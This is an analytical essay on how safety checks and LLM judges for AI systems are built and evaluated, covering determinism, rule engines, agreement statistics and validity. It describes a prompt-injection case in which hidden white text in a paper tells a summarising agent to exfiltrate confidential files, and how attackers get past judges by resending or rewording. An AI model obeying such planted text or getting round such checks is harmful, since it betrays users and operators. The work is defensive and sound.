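Suppose a bank's check approved a payment in March and a regulator asks about it in November. If the check is deterministic and the bank has kept the input, the version and the settings, an auditor can run it again and confirm that it produced that verdict. If the check is random, a different verdict in November might mean that somebody altered the record, or it might be due to chance.

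EigenAI uses this to settle disputes between parties who don't trust each other. The company that runs the model publishes an encrypted record of each answer and puts down a deposit. Anyone can ask independent verifiers to run the request again, and if their output differs from the record, the company loses money. This catches a company that advertises one model and runs a cheaper one.

Alves and colleagues define correctness as a match with the output of the declared model. In that sense, they write, "correctness can be proven by anyone through mere repetition". If the model wrongly approves a payment, every verifier will approve it too.

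Determinism also makes regression tests more useful. In a regression test, a developer runs a saved set of requests before and after a change and looks for verdicts that differ. If the check is deterministic, every difference comes from the change. But if 3% of verdicts differ whenever the check is rerun, a set of 1,000 requests will show about 30 differences even when the developer has changed nothing, and it will be hard to pick out ten that the change caused.

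*VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) builds this into a rule engine that decides whether an AI agent's action should go ahead, go to a human reviewer or be refused. Before new rules take effect, an operator can list the test cases that the engine would newly allow, send for review or refuse. The engine also stores the version of the rules behind each decision, so the operator can replay an old case under those rules.

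Determinism also makes it easier to find the cause of an error. An engineer can change one fact at a time and know that any new verdict comes from that change. VeriWeave does some of this automatically. It can show that an action it allowed would have gone to a reviewer if a certain document had been removed.

A deterministic check also stops an attacker from getting a rejected text through by sending it again. *The Instability of Safety* found that the median expected number of attempts needed to get a model to comply was two, across 454 combinations of prompt and model in which the model had complied at least once. An attacker can regain much of the advantage of repeated attempts by rewording the request, as the earlier arithmetic showed.

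These are good reasons to prefer a deterministic check to a random one with the same error rate. Most of them help with correctness indirectly, by making an error easier to reproduce, trace and fix once somebody has discovered that the verdict was wrong.

### Rules that the model can't override

The strongest argument for determinism in safety concerns authorisation, meaning which actions a system permits. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) gives the example of a researcher who asks an AI agent to summarise several papers. An attacker has hidden instructions in one of them, in white text on a white background, to collect confidential files and send them out. The model receives the researcher's request and the attacker's instructions as one stream of text, with nothing that reliably shows who wrote which part.

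Training can teach a model to ignore most hidden instructions, but Bhattarai and Vu argue that it can't guarantee the model will ignore all of them, and that a second model reading the same text has the same weakness. They compare the problem to SQL injection, in which attackers type database commands into a web form. Engineers solved that by sending commands and data to the database separately, instead of teaching software to recognise suspicious text.

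Bhattarai and Vu suggest a similar approach for agents. The model may only propose actions from a fixed list. An ordinary program then looks up who the user is and what the current session permits, and trusted software carries out the action only if the program allows it. If the program is correct and the agent has no other route to its tools, then no text, however persuasive, can cause a forbidden action.

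Repeatability by itself adds little to this protection. A judge with greedy decoding and batch-invariant kernels is also deterministic, but an attacker who finds a wording that gets past it can use that wording every time. Persuasive wording doesn't work on the program because its decision depends on facts that the attacker's text can't change, such as the user's identity.

Bhattarai and Vu only sketch their proof that no learned filter can give a guarantee, and the sketch more or less assumes that attackers can always find a text that gets past the filter. Their recommendation to put a fixed limit outside the model doesn't depend on the proof. As long as nobody can show that no text gets past the filter, a fixed limit is safer for any action that an operator can list in advance. They also restrict the claim to authorisation, so someone with permission to send emails can still send a harmful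 one.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* draws on practical experience to propose a similar design, in which a mechanical rejection overrides an LLM's approval. In the system it describes, one LLM rewrites an AI agent's prompt and another grades each rewrite. Fixed checks run first to limit the number of edits, search for instructions to read files, and confirm that the output format still works. A rewrite that fails any of these checks is never used, even if the grader would have approved it.

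Over about fifty rounds, the automatic gates rejected or reversed 13 rewrites. Six had passed both the fixed checks and the grader, and the system withdrew them only because results fell in a new test run, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The withdrawals were automatic, but they depended on comparing the agent's answers with a labelled set.

The paper lists three failures that have no deterministic remedy. In one, the judge confuses trivial faults with serious ones. For example, it marked an agent wrong for not flagging a stray semicolon, although the agent had correctly flagged an illegal 36-month contract term. In another, the judge rejects a correct explanation because it lacks the expected phrase. Recognising either mistake requires understanding what the text means.

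Fixed code also caused some of the failures. In an early version, a rewrite of a judge's prompt deleted the entire marking guide, and the judge's output no longer contained any scores. A deterministic rule in the software replaced each missing score with a 3 out of 5. Because a constant 3 was closer to the human scores than the judge's real scores had been, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the broken prompt.

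### From a written policy to a verdict

Policy engines and solvers can offer a firmer guarantee than a language model, but it covers only the last of four steps. Rashie and Rashi (2026), in *Type-Checked Compliance*, propose a typical design for AI agents that trade on financial markets:

1. A compliance officer writes a policy, such as a ban on trades that exceed 10% of the firm's available daily capital.
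2. An AI model translates the policy into a formal rule in Lean 4, a programming language for mathematical proofs.
3. When the agent proposes a trade, software extracts the relevant facts, such as the number of shares and the capital available.
4. Lean checks these facts against the rule, and the trade goes ahead only if Lean can prove that they satisfy it.

Lean's proof connects the extracted facts to the formal rule. It doesn't show that the rule expresses the policy or that the facts are true.

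The translation can go wrong without any error in the logic. The officer's sentence doesn't specify whether the limit applies to each trade or to the day's total. If the formal rule applies the limit to each trade separately, the agent can make ten trades of 9% each, and Lean will correctly prove that each one complies. The earlier rule that blocked every tool, including the login tools, until the user had logged in was also a faulty translation.

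Rashie and Rashi rely on Lean to catch such errors. When a translation doesn't compile, the AI model repairs it and tries again. This should remove badly formed rules, but Lean can't check whether a well-formed rule matches what the officer meant. Rashie and Rashi call the translation layer the system's main vulnerability. The part of their paper with translation error rates in its heading describes the repair process but gives no rate.

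Even a correctly translated rule can give the wrong result if the facts supplied to it are wrong. Suppose a company requires a second signature on payments above €10,000, and this rule has been translated correctly. An AI agent asks to pay a German supplier's invoice for €48.500,00, which is German notation for €48,500. The software that extracts the amount mistakes the full stop for a decimal point and reads 48.5. The solver proves that 48.5 is not above 10,000, so the check does not require a second signature. The payment system, which has the correct amount on file, transfers €48,500.

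Nobody tried to evade the limit, and the proof is valid. If the extraction software is deterministic, every audit will reproduce the verdict. The company could take the amount from the instruction that the payment system will carry out, so that the amount checked can't differ from the amount paid, but a better solver wouldn't help.

Not every misreading makes the verdict wrong. If the software had read €120 as €210, the verdict would still have been right. A buyer therefore can't infer the check's error rate from the extraction step's error rate alone, and needs to test the whole sequence.

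Bray and colleagues did this for a system that answers questions about company data. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, interpreted each question, and fixed rules then selected a program that people had written and reviewed in advance. The system gave the right answer with the right supporting records in all 55 runs that began with a user's question. Those runs covered only 11 questions, each asked five times, so they are weak evidence of how often the model would misinterpret a new one.

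When Qwen3-8B and two models of similar size had to write their own database queries, none of 330 attempts met the same strict standard. The comparison favours the fixed programs because they had already been written for these questions. Even so, several of the procedures that the models wrote at temperature 0 were repeatable from run to run but wrong. Bray and colleagues state that their system's guarantee applies only after the system has accepted an interpretation of the question, and that the interpretation, the data or the policy may still be wrong.

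### A rule engine compared with people

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues tested VeriWeave in two ways and got very different results. In one test, on 60,000 artificial cases, it made the right decision 98.88% of the time and allowed no forbidden action. The answer key for these cases used the same evidence and review requirements that the engine enforces, so the score mainly shows that the engine applies its rules as intended.

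They also removed parts of the engine one at a time. Without its evidence requirement, VeriWeave wrongly allowed an action in 28.7% of cases, though it would be just as deterministic.

For the second test, Mohsenzadegan and colleagues constructed 150 cases based on EU and Austrian law. Two people judged every case without seeing each other's answers or any system's decisions, and they agreed on all 150. The researchers compared several systems with these judgments. These included two simple methods: role-based access control, which decides by a user's job, and attribute-based access control, which decides by listed properties of the request. They also included the general-purpose policy engines OPA and Cedar, and the language model Gemma 4 31B.

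| System | Correct decisions | Wrongly allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Role-based access control | 24.0% | 0% |
| Attribute-based access control | 42.7% | 9.3% |
| OPA | 80.0% | 0% |
| Cedar | 80.0% | 0% |
| VeriWeave | 80.0% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.3% | 0% |

All five rule-based systems are deterministic, and their scores range from 24% to 80%. Gemma ran at temperature 0, which doesn't guarantee identical output, and agreed with the two people most often.

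VeriWeave's only errors were sending 30 of the 80 permissible actions to a human reviewer when both people would have allowed them. The likely cause is that the engine faithfully applied a policy stricter than the two people thought necessary, since the developers' own draft answers were also stricter than the two people's on 30 cases.

An operator might still choose VeriWeave, because a needless review takes time while a wrongly allowed action can do lasting damage. But Gemma didn't wrongly allow anything in this test either, so the test gives little support for that choice. The test also had only 70 cases that the two people would not have allowed, and zero errors in 70 can't rule out a true error rate of around 4% for either system.

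### What a check can enforce exactly

No check can enforce certain policies without error. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that if a model can produce any text at all, a check that blocks everything forbidden and passes everything else exists only for decidable policies. A policy is decidable if some algorithm can determine, for every possible text, whether the policy forbids it. Such a check would itself be an algorithm of this kind, so it cannot exist for an undecidable policy.

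A ban on a list of phrases is decidable, because software can search any text for them, but a ban on programs that would delete a user's files is not. For example, a program might perform a long calculation and delete the files if the calculation ever finishes. Classifying such programs correctly requires determining whether their calculations will finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. Any check on such a policy makes infinitely many errors, and if it blocks every harmful program, it also blocks infinitely many harmless ones. Adding randomness doesn't avoid the problem.

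Infinitely many errors can still be extremely rare, and Amer and colleagues show that this result puts no minimum on a check's average error rate in ordinary use. The theorem also assumes that texts can be of any length. If a model's answers have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, and a perfect check exists in principle, even if nobody knows how to build it. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee of perfection, but how often a particular check fails has to be measured.

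For some policies, a monitor can also avoid the problem by watching actions instead of predicting them. It can let the program run and stop it when it is about to delete a file. It doesn't have to predict whether the calculation will finish, and it makes no errors in either direction if somebody has specified the forbidden actions and the monitor can detect and stop all of them. Bhattarai and Vu's program outside the model works on the same principle. This approach doesn't work when the harm lies in the meaning of a text, because the monitor then has to judge the text before anyone reads it.

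Determinism is directly relevant to safety when someone can fully define what is forbidden using the information the check receives. A €10,000 limit on transfers meets this condition if the check receives the amount that the bank will actually transfer. A ban on helping people build weapons doesn't, because someone or something first has to decide which answers would help. A deterministic check applies that decision the same way every time, whether or not it was right.

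## Agreement between runs and between judges: what experiments found

Researchers have run LLM judges repeatedly on the same answers and compared their verdicts with each other's and with people's. As the arithmetic allows, some judges agree almost perfectly with themselves across runs but disagree with people. However, the most obvious measure of agreement can make two judges look far more alike than they are.

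### How researchers measure agreement

Raw agreement is the percentage of items on which two judges give the same verdict. It can mislead when harm is rare. Suppose two judges each flag 20 of 1,000 requests, but only 5 requests are on both lists:

| | Judge B flags | Judge B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A flags | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Judge A passes | 15 | 965 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

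The judges agreed on 970 requests, or 97%, but both let almost all of these through. Of the 35 requests that at least one judge flagged, both flagged 5.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two judges would reach by chance:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each judge flagged as many requests as it actually did but picked them at random. In the example, p_e is 0.02² + 0.98², or 96.08%. Kappa is therefore 0.0092/0.0392, or about 0.23, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. If each judge had flagged half of the requests, the same raw agreement of 97% would have given a kappa of 0.94.

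It helps to see both raw agreement and kappa, because when one verdict is very rare, a few disagreements can pull kappa close to zero. It also matters whether the two figures cover the same items. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judges with people on MT-Bench, a widely used set of paired chatbot answers. The judge with the highest kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the human choice 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51. Correcting for chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since a chance agreement of 50% would give a kappa of 0.70. The raw figure leaves out pairs that people called ties, which may account for much of the remaining difference.

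According to *Measurement Without Validity*, Cohen's kappa works only for two fixed raters who both judge every item. Fleiss' kappa works for three or more raters if every item gets the same number of ratings. Krippendorff's alpha also works when ratings are missing, and on a five-point scale it can count a one-point disagreement as less serious than a four-point one.

For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which expresses reliability as a share of variance, as classical test theory does. Its two main forms measure consistency and absolute agreement. If one judge scores three answers 1, 2 and 3, and another scores them 3, 4 and 5, the consistency form is 1 because the answers differ by the same amounts in both judges' scores. The absolute-agreement form is only 0.33 because the second judge always scores two points higher.

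Measuring consistency instead of absolute agreement can change the conclusion. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) compared LLM judges with experts who had psychiatric training. For empathy, GPT-4o had a consistency ICC of 0.84 but an absolute-agreement ICC of 0.29, and on average it scored answers 0.8 points too high on a five-point scale.

### Judges compared with themselves

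*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* measured consistency and accuracy in the same experiment. GPT-2, a very small language model from 2019, wrote 300 answers to 100 questions covering facts, mathematics, reasoning, writing and following instructions. Nine people scored every answer from 0 to 100. Two judges, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, then scored each answer three times using the same instructions.

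| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with human scores | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average error, in points | 27.7 | 18.6 |
| Average overestimate, in points | 23.0 | 9.5 |

LLaMA was the more consistent but less accurate judge. The difference in correlation is small enough to be due to chance, but the difference in average error is not. Subtracting 23 points from every LLaMA score would remove the average overestimate, but the correlation would still be 0.275. LLaMA's correlation with human judgments also depended heavily on the subject, at 0.592 on factual questions and 0.026 on mathematics.

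The two judges' scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.531) than either judge's scores did with people's scores. Using one judge to confirm the other would therefore have given false reassurance.

This evidence is limited because both judges are small models from 2024, and they marked general quality, not safety. GPT-2 is also so weak that many of its answers were probably bad in similar ways, and a narrow range of quality tends to lower correlations. A modern judge might do much better when marking stronger answers.

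Norman and colleagues found a similar mismatch in some newer judges. They ran each judge at temperature 0 and showed it every pair of answers in both orders, so a judge unaffected by position would pick the first answer half the time. Of the 16 judges tested for both test–retest reliability and position bias, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability above 0.95 but clearly favoured one position. Qwen's rate of picking the first answer was 19 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model.

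### Six judges, six languages

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* studied safety verdicts on answers to about 350 requests. Most requests asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions about people, and 56 concerned violence, crime, self-harm and similar subjects. GPT-4o-mini answered all the requests, and the researchers used Google Translate to translate the requests and answers into French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Telugu. Six LLM judges then answered six yes-or-no questions about each response, including whether it refused the request and whether it was safe.

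The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for those two questions. The first two rows compare each judge with itself across the six languages, and the last two compare the six judges within each language.

| | Violence and crime | Advice and decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Same judge, "Did it refuse?" | 0.86 to 0.99 | 0.00 to 0.86 |
| Same judge, "Is it safe?" | 0.37 to 0.80 | 0.09 to 0.58 |
| Different judges, "Did it refuse?" | 0.89 to 0.93 | 0.05 to 0.60 |
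| Different judges, "Is it safe?" | 0.42 to 0.61 | −0.04 to −0.01 |

The judges were most stable on refusals of violent or criminal requests, which are easy to recognise in any language. The low alpha values for refusals in the right-hand column are weak evidence of disagreement. Almost none of the advice answers were refusals, so raw agreement was above 99% and alpha depended on a handful of cases.

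GPT-4o-mini is missing from the first two rows of the right-hand column. The model, which had also written the advice answers, gave all of them the same safety verdict in every language, so its raw agreement was 100% and its alpha was undefined.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each advice answer in ten ways, for example more formally or more briefly. Individual judges' alphas across the rewrites ranged from 0.63 to 0.82 for refusal but from 0.08 to 0.65 for safety. Judges were also inconsistent on whether an answer explained itself (0.24 to 0.47), but their changed judgments may not always have been mistakes, because one rewrite cut the answer to a sentence or two and could easily have removed the explanation.

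Different judges agreed on 74% to 79% of verdicts about whether the advice was safe, but this was no better than chance (alpha was slightly below zero). Much of the disagreement came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which called most of the advice unsafe and matched the other judges only 45% of the time. The published averages imply that the other five matched one another about 93% of the time.

A majority vote would have overruled Haiku, but Haiku may have been right, because the judges' instructions listed advice in regulated fields, where bad guidance can cause harm, as an example of unsafe content. The study had no reference labels to show which verdict was correct.

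In one case, GPT-4o-mini predicted a loan applicant's credit score without explanation or warning. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the English answer safe and its Hindi translation unsafe. A human reviewer agreed with the unsafe verdict.

Random variation between runs doesn't explain all such changes. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) measured how often safety judges changed their verdicts when nothing else had changed, and counted only changes above that baseline. Increasing the baseline runs from three to six made the baseline more precise, but the judges' unreasonable changes remained.

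### Why judges can be wrong together

Developers often use a panel of judges in the hope that different models will make different mistakes. But models learn from much of the same text and through similar training, so they may miss the same problems.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A standard formula converts the panel into an equivalent number of independent judges:

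effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, the panel had about 2.2 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number above 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine gave the same answer, it was correct 90.9% of the time, not the 99.99% expected from independent judges. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

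These figures may exaggerate the problem. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree and treated the majority label from 100 people as correct, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. However, the panel had only 2.0 effective votes in a separate test on pairs of chatbot answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten other judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and that model family, prompt style or training seed didn't simply explain the shared errors. A second model's agreement is therefore weaker evidence than an independent judge's agreement would be.

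*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that how much a panel of safety judges agreed on each type of harmful behaviour did not reliably predict how accurate the judges were. Methods that look for disagreement also tend to miss errors that most judges share. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) examined items on which at least 80% of judges chose the same answer. Its method could identify some of the wrong verdicts, but other methods struggled to do so.

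Judges can also err in the same direction. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four LLM judges and two independent clinicians assessed whether medical answers were suitably cautious. All four LLM judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician, and adding a fifth lenient judge would not have made the panel's verdict stricter. However, the sample had only 50 answers, and the two clinicians agreed only moderately with each other.

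How well judges agree also depends on what they are judging. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models would help someone misuse chemistry or biology. GPT-4o-mini scored how well each model resisted such requests ("defence") and how usable any harmful answers were. Five other judges then rescored a sample. Four of the five ranked cases much as GPT-4o-mini did on defence, with rank correlations above 0.79, but on usability all five correlations were between 0.42 and 0.58.

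Jin and colleagues checked agreement with people as well as between judges, by asking three experts to score 50 items of each kind. GPT-4o-mini's rankings correlated with the experts' average rankings at 0.78 for defence and 0.63 for harm. But on a 100-point scale, its scores were 23.8 points higher than the experts' for defence and 18.4 points higher for harm. It therefore made the models look better defended, and their harmful answers more dangerous, than the experts thought. Jin and colleagues use the judge only to rank models, not to measure absolute risk, but an operator who blocks everything above a fixed score needs the scores themselves to be right.

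Safety was also among the least reliable qualities in the mental-health study by Badawi and colleagues, with consistency ICCs from 0.26 to 0.69. This may be partly because the experts gave all nine models average safety scores between 4.46 and 4.96 out of 5, which left few differences for the judges to detect.

### Gaps in published evaluations

*Measurement Without Validity* surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI, mostly AI agents, and found that 26 (47%) gave no chance-corrected measure of agreement and 44 (80%) either omitted such a measure, used an unsuitable one or reported it incompletely. The second figure is less certain. The author and three LLMs classified every paper separately, and they agreed well on which statistic each paper used (alpha 0.834) but less well on whether it was suitable (0.536). Their estimates of the share of papers with a problem ranged from 61% to 84%. The author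 also selected papers to cover known types of failure, so the survey can't show how common those failures are in the field.

Some well-known tests of AI agents leave little room for such statistics because they mark every answer with a single deterministic rule. Without a second rater, agreement between raters is undefined rather than perfect. *Measurement Without Validity* gives the example of a question about the capital of France, marked by a rule that accepts any answer containing "Paris". The rule would accept "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" every time, with no second rater to disagree.

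People can still mark the same answers and compare their marks with the rule's, but that tests validity. The paper cites an experiment in which a rule of this type had a kappa of 0.049 with each of two people, while the two people had a kappa of 0.835 with each other.

The paper also proposes a formula for how faults combine across an evaluation:

V_total ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

V₁ is how well the test's tasks represent the ability of interest, V₂ is how closely simulated users resemble real ones, and V₃ is how well the marking agrees with an independent reference. If these are 0.70, 0.80 and 0.75, overall validity is supposedly at most their product, 0.42. The paper presents this bound as a heuristic, not a theorem, and a simple example shows that it can fail.

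Suppose each value is the share of test cases that a stage handles correctly. If the three stages fail independently, all three handle 42% of cases correctly. But if they tend to fail on the same difficult cases, that share can be up to 70%, and if they fail on different cases, it may be as low as 25%. So the product is an estimate that assumes independence, not an upper limit. The paper claims it is an upper limit even when one company's models handle all three stages, but shared failures seem especially likely then.

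Using kappa for V₃ causes another problem, because kappa depends on how common harm is. A check with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a kappa of 0.80 with the truth when half the items are harmful, but only 0.24 when 2% are. For one customer-service test, the paper estimates V₁ at 0.62 and V₂ at 0.88. If that check marked the test, the formula's limit would be 0.44 with half the items harmful and 0.13 with 2% harmful. The paper recommends redesigning any evaluation that scores 0.30 or less, so an evaluation using the same check could pass or fail depending on the mix of items. The formula usefully shows that good marking can't make up for unrepresentative tasks, but a buyer shouldn't rely on the number it gives.

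### What disagreement can reveal

Disagreement is often more informative than agreement. If two judges give opposite verdicts on whether a request breaks a rule, either at least one of them is wrong or the rule doesn't settle the case.

Disagreement can show that a rule is unclear or that the judge lacks information. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) gave one small judge three wordings of the instructions for labelling about 2.5 million model outputs. All three versions agreed on 80.2% of outputs labelled as compliance, but only 62.3% of those labelled as refusals and 33.2% for the narrower category of source isolation. The paper suggests that some behaviours were hard to tell apart because the judge saw only the output, without the original request. In that case, showing the judge the request would help more than running it again. Similarly,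 the operators of the six-judge panel could have clarified whether financial advice counts as unsafe instead of letting a majority decide.

Low agreement between runs is also a sign that a single run isn't enough. In *Rating Roulette*, the most consistent judge on MT-Bench gave the same judgment in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. *The Coin Flip Judge?* found that a majority vote needed 11 runs on average to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from 50 runs. A product that blocks requests after one run of such a judge may act on a verdict the judge wouldn't usually give. Low self-agreement also limits how accurate those single verdicts can be, as the earlier bounds showed.

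Making a judge deterministic removes this warning sign. If a judge gives "unsafe" a probability of 51% on one request and 99% on another, greedy decoding will return "unsafe" for both on every run. To find the borderline requests, an operator would have to look at the probabilities, reword the requests or compare the verdicts with those of another check.

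## Construct validity: does the check respond to the harm it names?

Two judges may both label an angry, threatening message a threat because it threatens someone, or because its tone is angry. They agree in either case, so agreement figures can't show which feature they respond to, and that is the question of construct validity. Their labels would reveal the difference on an angry message that threatens nobody, or a polite one that threatens someone.

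### What the theories of validity require

Cronbach and Meehl (1955) argued in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* that when no outside measure fully defines an attribute, a tester has to state how the attribute should relate to other things and then see whether the scores fit those relations. They called these expected relations a nomological network.

"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" gives the example of an imaginary test of proneness to anxiety. Its scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam, but the test might be measuring academic ambition instead. Suppose the scores also correlate 0.45 with other students' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. The test is then unlikely to be measuring ambition.

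A detector of harmful requests would need a similar network. It should flag more requests from accounts that the operator later bans for fraud than from ordinary accounts, and more requests for working instructions than for general facts. It should give the same result whether a question is in American or Indian English, and whether it is polite or rude.

Cronbach and Meehl wrote that whether stable scores count in a test's favour depends on the theory of the attribute. They considered an experiment more powerful than testing people again later. For a safety check, the experiment is to edit the text in a way that changes the harm and little else. A check should give the same verdict on the same text every time, but different verdicts on "How do I get into my locked car?" and "How do I get into my neighbour's locked car?"

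Validation also convinces only people who accept the definition behind it. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, they may look at the same evidence and disagree about whether a test measures aggressiveness. A vendor may define harmful financial content only as fraud, while a bank also wants to block unlicensed investment advice. The vendor's evidence doesn't cover the bank's use, so the bank has to do its own validation.

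In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to separate an attribute from the method of measuring it. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) summarises their idea: different methods of measuring one thing should agree (convergent evidence), and measurements of different things should agree less, even when they share a method (discriminant evidence). Suppose an operator has a trained classifier and an LLM judge each score conversations for fraud and harassment. The judge's fraud scores should correlate more strongly with the classifier's fraud scores than with the judge's own harassment scores. If they don't, the scores may reflect how the judge scores in general more than the amount of fraud.

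In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick argued that validity is a property of how people interpret and act on test scores, not of the test itself. Kane turned this view into a procedure in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013). The tester writes out the reasoning from a score to a decision, including all its assumptions, and evaluates whether each assumption is plausible.

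Suppose a check flags a message about self-harm and the chatbot responds by ending the conversation. That response is justified only if the check responded to what the message meant, the operator's definition of self-harm is sensible, and ending the conversation helps. Ending it probably doesn't help, but the same flag might still be a good reason to show the user a crisis line.

In *The Concept of Validity* (2004), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden reject this approach as too concerned with evidence and interpretation. They hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. On this view, validity is a property of the test and does not depend on what anyone can prove about it.

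This condition is hard for a detector of "harmful requests" to meet. If "harmful" means "forbidden by the operator's policy", the attribute exists to the extent that the policy settles each case. If it means "likely to lead to injury", it depends partly on who is asking, which the text may not reveal. A frightened parent and a poisoner can type the same question about bleach, so the difference in their intentions can't cause a difference in the detector's verdict.

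*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) proves the equivalent result for permissions. If two situations look identical to a check but only one is authorised, a deterministic check must get one of them wrong, and a random check is right half the time on average. Xiao constructed 64 such pairs. A check that saw only the text got 64 of the 128 cases right, while one that could also look up the permissions got all 128. A check needs more information to tell such cases apart, however consistent it is.

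These theorists disagree about what validity is, but a buyer can often ignore the disagreement. The earlier tests of invariance (whether the verdict stays the same after irrelevant edits) and responsiveness (whether it changes with the harm) cover most of what they require. The disagreement matters more when a vendor calls a check "valid" without naming a use, which Messick and Kane would consider an incomplete claim.

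### Covering too little and responding to the wrong thing

Messick describes two main threats to construct validity. An assessment can leave out important parts of the construct, which is called construct underrepresentation, or it can respond to something outside the construct, which is called construct-irrelevant variance. A filter that looks for the word "suicide" to find users at risk does both:

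| Message | Is the writer at risk? | Filter's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "I keep thinking about suicide" | Probably | Flag |
| "Everyone would be better off without me" | Probably | Pass |
| "Is *Suicide Squad* suitable for a 12-year-old?" | No | Flag |
| "What time does the pool open?" | No | Pass |

The filter misses the message about being "better off without me" because people can express despair without using the word it looks for, and it flags the question about the film because that word has other uses.

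Messick calls the irrelevant part of a score "excess reliable variance". It is systematic error, since the filter will flag the film title every time.

Fixing one fault can worsen the other. Adding "better off without me" to the list would catch the missed message, but it would also flag a manager who writes that the weekly meeting would be "better off without me". Messick thought every assessment has both faults to some extent.

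An LLM judge would probably handle all four messages correctly, but LLM judges respond to irrelevant features too. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) cites an experiment in which an apology at the start of an answer shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%.

What counts as irrelevant depends on how we define what is being measured. In Messick's example, skill in explaining mathematics is arguably irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but is part of the broader "mathematical power" that some schools want to teach. Likewise, the film title is irrelevant to a check meant to find users at risk, but it is relevant in an app for small children whose operator wants to avoid the subject altogether.

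Cronbach and Meehl show how to set rough limits on how much of a test's variance is irrelevant to what it is meant to measure. Suppose we define creativity as independent of knowledge, and a test of creativity correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic. The square of a correlation is the share of variance two measures have in common, so at least 16% of the creativity test's reliable variance is irrelevant. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a task that requires creativity, the relevant share is tentatively at least 36%. The relevant share then lies between 36% and 84%. A developer could make the same calculation for a threat detector and a count of swear words, provided that threats and swearing are unrelated in the sample.

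### Five scorers on the same answers

Researchers usually measure a model's safety with a benchmark, which consists of a set of prompts and a scorer that labels each answer safe or unsafe. The scorer is itself a safety check, and an operator could connect it, with the same instructions, to a live chatbot and block every answer it labels unsafe. If two scorers label an answer differently, guardrails built from them would too.

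Khan and Hadfield-Menell separated the prompts in five safety benchmarks from the scorers. All five base their harm categories on the usage policies of major AI companies, so one might expect them to measure roughly the same thing. Thirteen open models answered every prompt once, and each scorer then judged all the answers. This produced 25 combinations of prompt set and scorer, including the five the benchmarks' developers intended.

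The table shows how the scorers judged the answers to one benchmark's prompts, those of ForbiddenQuestions:

| Scorer | What it looks for | Answers labelled unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | About 12% |
| HEx-PHI | A high score for violating a written policy | About 29% |
| HarmEval | Any ethical concern | About 35% |
| StrongREJECT | A specific and convincing answer instead of a refusal | About 45% |
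| ForbiddenQuestions | Some level of answer | 97.4% |

The scorers judged the same answers, so the differences come entirely from the scoring. A buyer would think the models were extremely dangerous after seeing only the bottom row, but might think they were fairly safe after seeing only the top row.

The ForbiddenQuestions scorer also labelled nearly everything unsafe on the other prompt sets. It behaves much like the line of code that always returns "safe", but with the opposite verdict. Khan and Hadfield-Menell left it out of their model comparison because it hardly distinguished between the models.

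Khan and Hadfield-Menell also measured how much a model's unsafe rate depended on the benchmark's prompts and on its scorer. Changing only the scorer gave the rates a median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points, compared with 9.9 for changing only the prompts. But the scorer had the larger effect for only 8 of the 13 models, and they call the comparison suggestive.

The JailbreakBench scorer's results varied least across prompt sets, with an average standard deviation of 0.056. Khan and Hadfield-Menell think this is because the scorer requires specific harmful details. They may be right, but the scorer also labels few answers unsafe, which leaves its rates less room to vary. Stability across prompt sets isn't necessarily a merit, because a good scorer should give different rates when one set draws out more harmful answers than another.

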